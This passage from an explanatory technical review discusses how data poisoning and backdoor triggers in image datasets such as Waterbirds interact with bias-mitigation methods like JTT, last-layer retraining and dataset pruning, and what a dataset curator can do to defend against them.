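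Retraining the last layer on a trusted balanced set is more promising. If the attacker cannot alter that set, retraining cannot amplify any poison. The rest of the network has still learned from poisoned data and may respond to the trigger, but retraining does not teach the new layer to use that response, because the trigger never appears in the retraining images. Experiments are needed to show whether this is enough to disable a backdoor, and a targeted attack that moves the target's internal representation might well survive.

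The same set could also help a poisoning defence. Some defences compare the training data with 10 to 1,000 images known to be clean. If those images have the usual mix of backgrounds, they will contain hardly any waterbirds on land, and the defence may discard such images from the training set. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest using a balanced set instead, but they did not test this. They warn that it may be difficult to collect enough minority images and to keep poisoned images out.

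Defences that assume poisons are easy to learn probably won't discard images that break the background correlation, since these are harder to learn. But a small number of poisons may also be hard to learn, so such a defence could miss the attacks that JTT would amplify.

AutoBackSwap does not select images, so it cannot amplify a rare one. It might also disable some triggers. The white square in the backdoor attack is in a corner of the picture, so it would usually be left behind when the program cuts out the bird. It would then appear behind landbirds as often as behind waterbirds and no longer predict the label. The same would happen to snow that an attacker had put behind some of the cats. Triggers on the animal itself, wrong labels and small perturbations of the animal's pixels would survive. These are predictions, because the paper's main experiments do not include poisoned data.

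Measuring the difficulty of the bird and the background separately could also help. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* does this with two networks. The first learns mainly the background, because training keeps giving more weight to images that are already easy for it. The second trains with the first network's predictions added to its own, so it has to learn whatever the background does not explain. A genuine waterbird on land should be hard for the first network and fairly easy for the second, while a relabelled landbird on land should be hard for both, a difference that a single loss cannot show. The paper uses these scores to choose training images, not to find poison, and the second network might learn the trigger, which would make the poisons look easy.

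### Pruning a dataset

Removing images can also help minority groups. In *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) remove the training examples that contribute most to a model's failures on those groups. They estimate each example's effect on the model's predictions, much as Khaddaj and colleagues do to detect backdoors, and need to remove only a small number. Unlike EPIc, their method does not remove images just for being unusual.

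Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, similarly trace a shortcut to a small set of training images and remove them. Shipman (2025) writes in the university's press release that this pruning has no significant adverse effects. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, ordinary training on a selected tenth of Waterbirds gave a worst-group accuracy 11.33 points higher than training on the whole set.

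Pruning methods with other aims can make the problem worse. Many developers prune datasets to save computing time, and Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) found in *DROP* that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers. In *FairCore*, Bukkapatnam, Karuturi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the harm to each group when a method chooses *m* images to represent the whole dataset. The bound grows with *n*/(*n*<sub>j</sub>*m*), where *n* is the size of the dataset and *n*<sub>j</sub> is the size of the group. If the groups were otherwise alike, the bound would be about 62 times as high for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

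Compressing a dataset into a few synthetic images carries a similar risk. Cui, Wang and colleagues found that such compression amplifies background bias (*Ameliorate Spurious Correlations in Dataset Condensation*). Freese and Theunissen (2026) also report that two popular pruning methods fail when many labels are wrong (*Data Pruning*).

### What a curator can do now

The easiest step is to count how often each background appears with each class. An audit like the one for Salient ImageNet, in which people judged the image regions a network responded to, can reveal spurious features nobody thought to count. Neither check shows whether an attacker added a feature, because a planted background can look exactly like a natural one.

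Cleaning should come before training, because a network can keep a planted pattern even after further training without the altered images. Yang and colleagues also estimated those images' influence mathematically and tried to cancel it, but the learned correlation remained.

A curator who uses JTT or EPIc should inspect the images they flag before amplifying or deleting them. In the poisoned Waterbirds data, JTT flagged about 400 images, which one person could check in an afternoon. Someone who knows birds could spot the relabelled ones, but not clean-label poisons. Checking is much harder on larger datasets such as CelebA, where JTT flagged almost 19,000 faces. In the Waterbirds experiment where JTT amplified no poisons, worst-group accuracy was 81.4% instead of 78.0%, and the backdoor success rate was 0.5% instead of 20.4%, which gives an idea of what perfect checking could achieve on that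 dataset.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* shows that repeating or upweighting images from the smaller class can reduce worst-group accuracy as training continues, so balancing the classes is not a substitute for balancing the backgrounds.

A curator would also benefit from collecting a small set of photographs from a trusted source, with every class on every common background. They can use some to retrain the last layer and keep the rest to measure worst-group accuracy after every change to the data. If some combinations are impossible to photograph, the curator can create them by swapping backgrounds, after marking a few hundred images by hand.

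On clean Waterbirds data, retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy on the usual mix of backgrounds by about four points. That loss is reasonable if the model will be used on images with unusual backgrounds or if an attacker can choose the background, but it may not be for a fixed camera whose scenery never changes.
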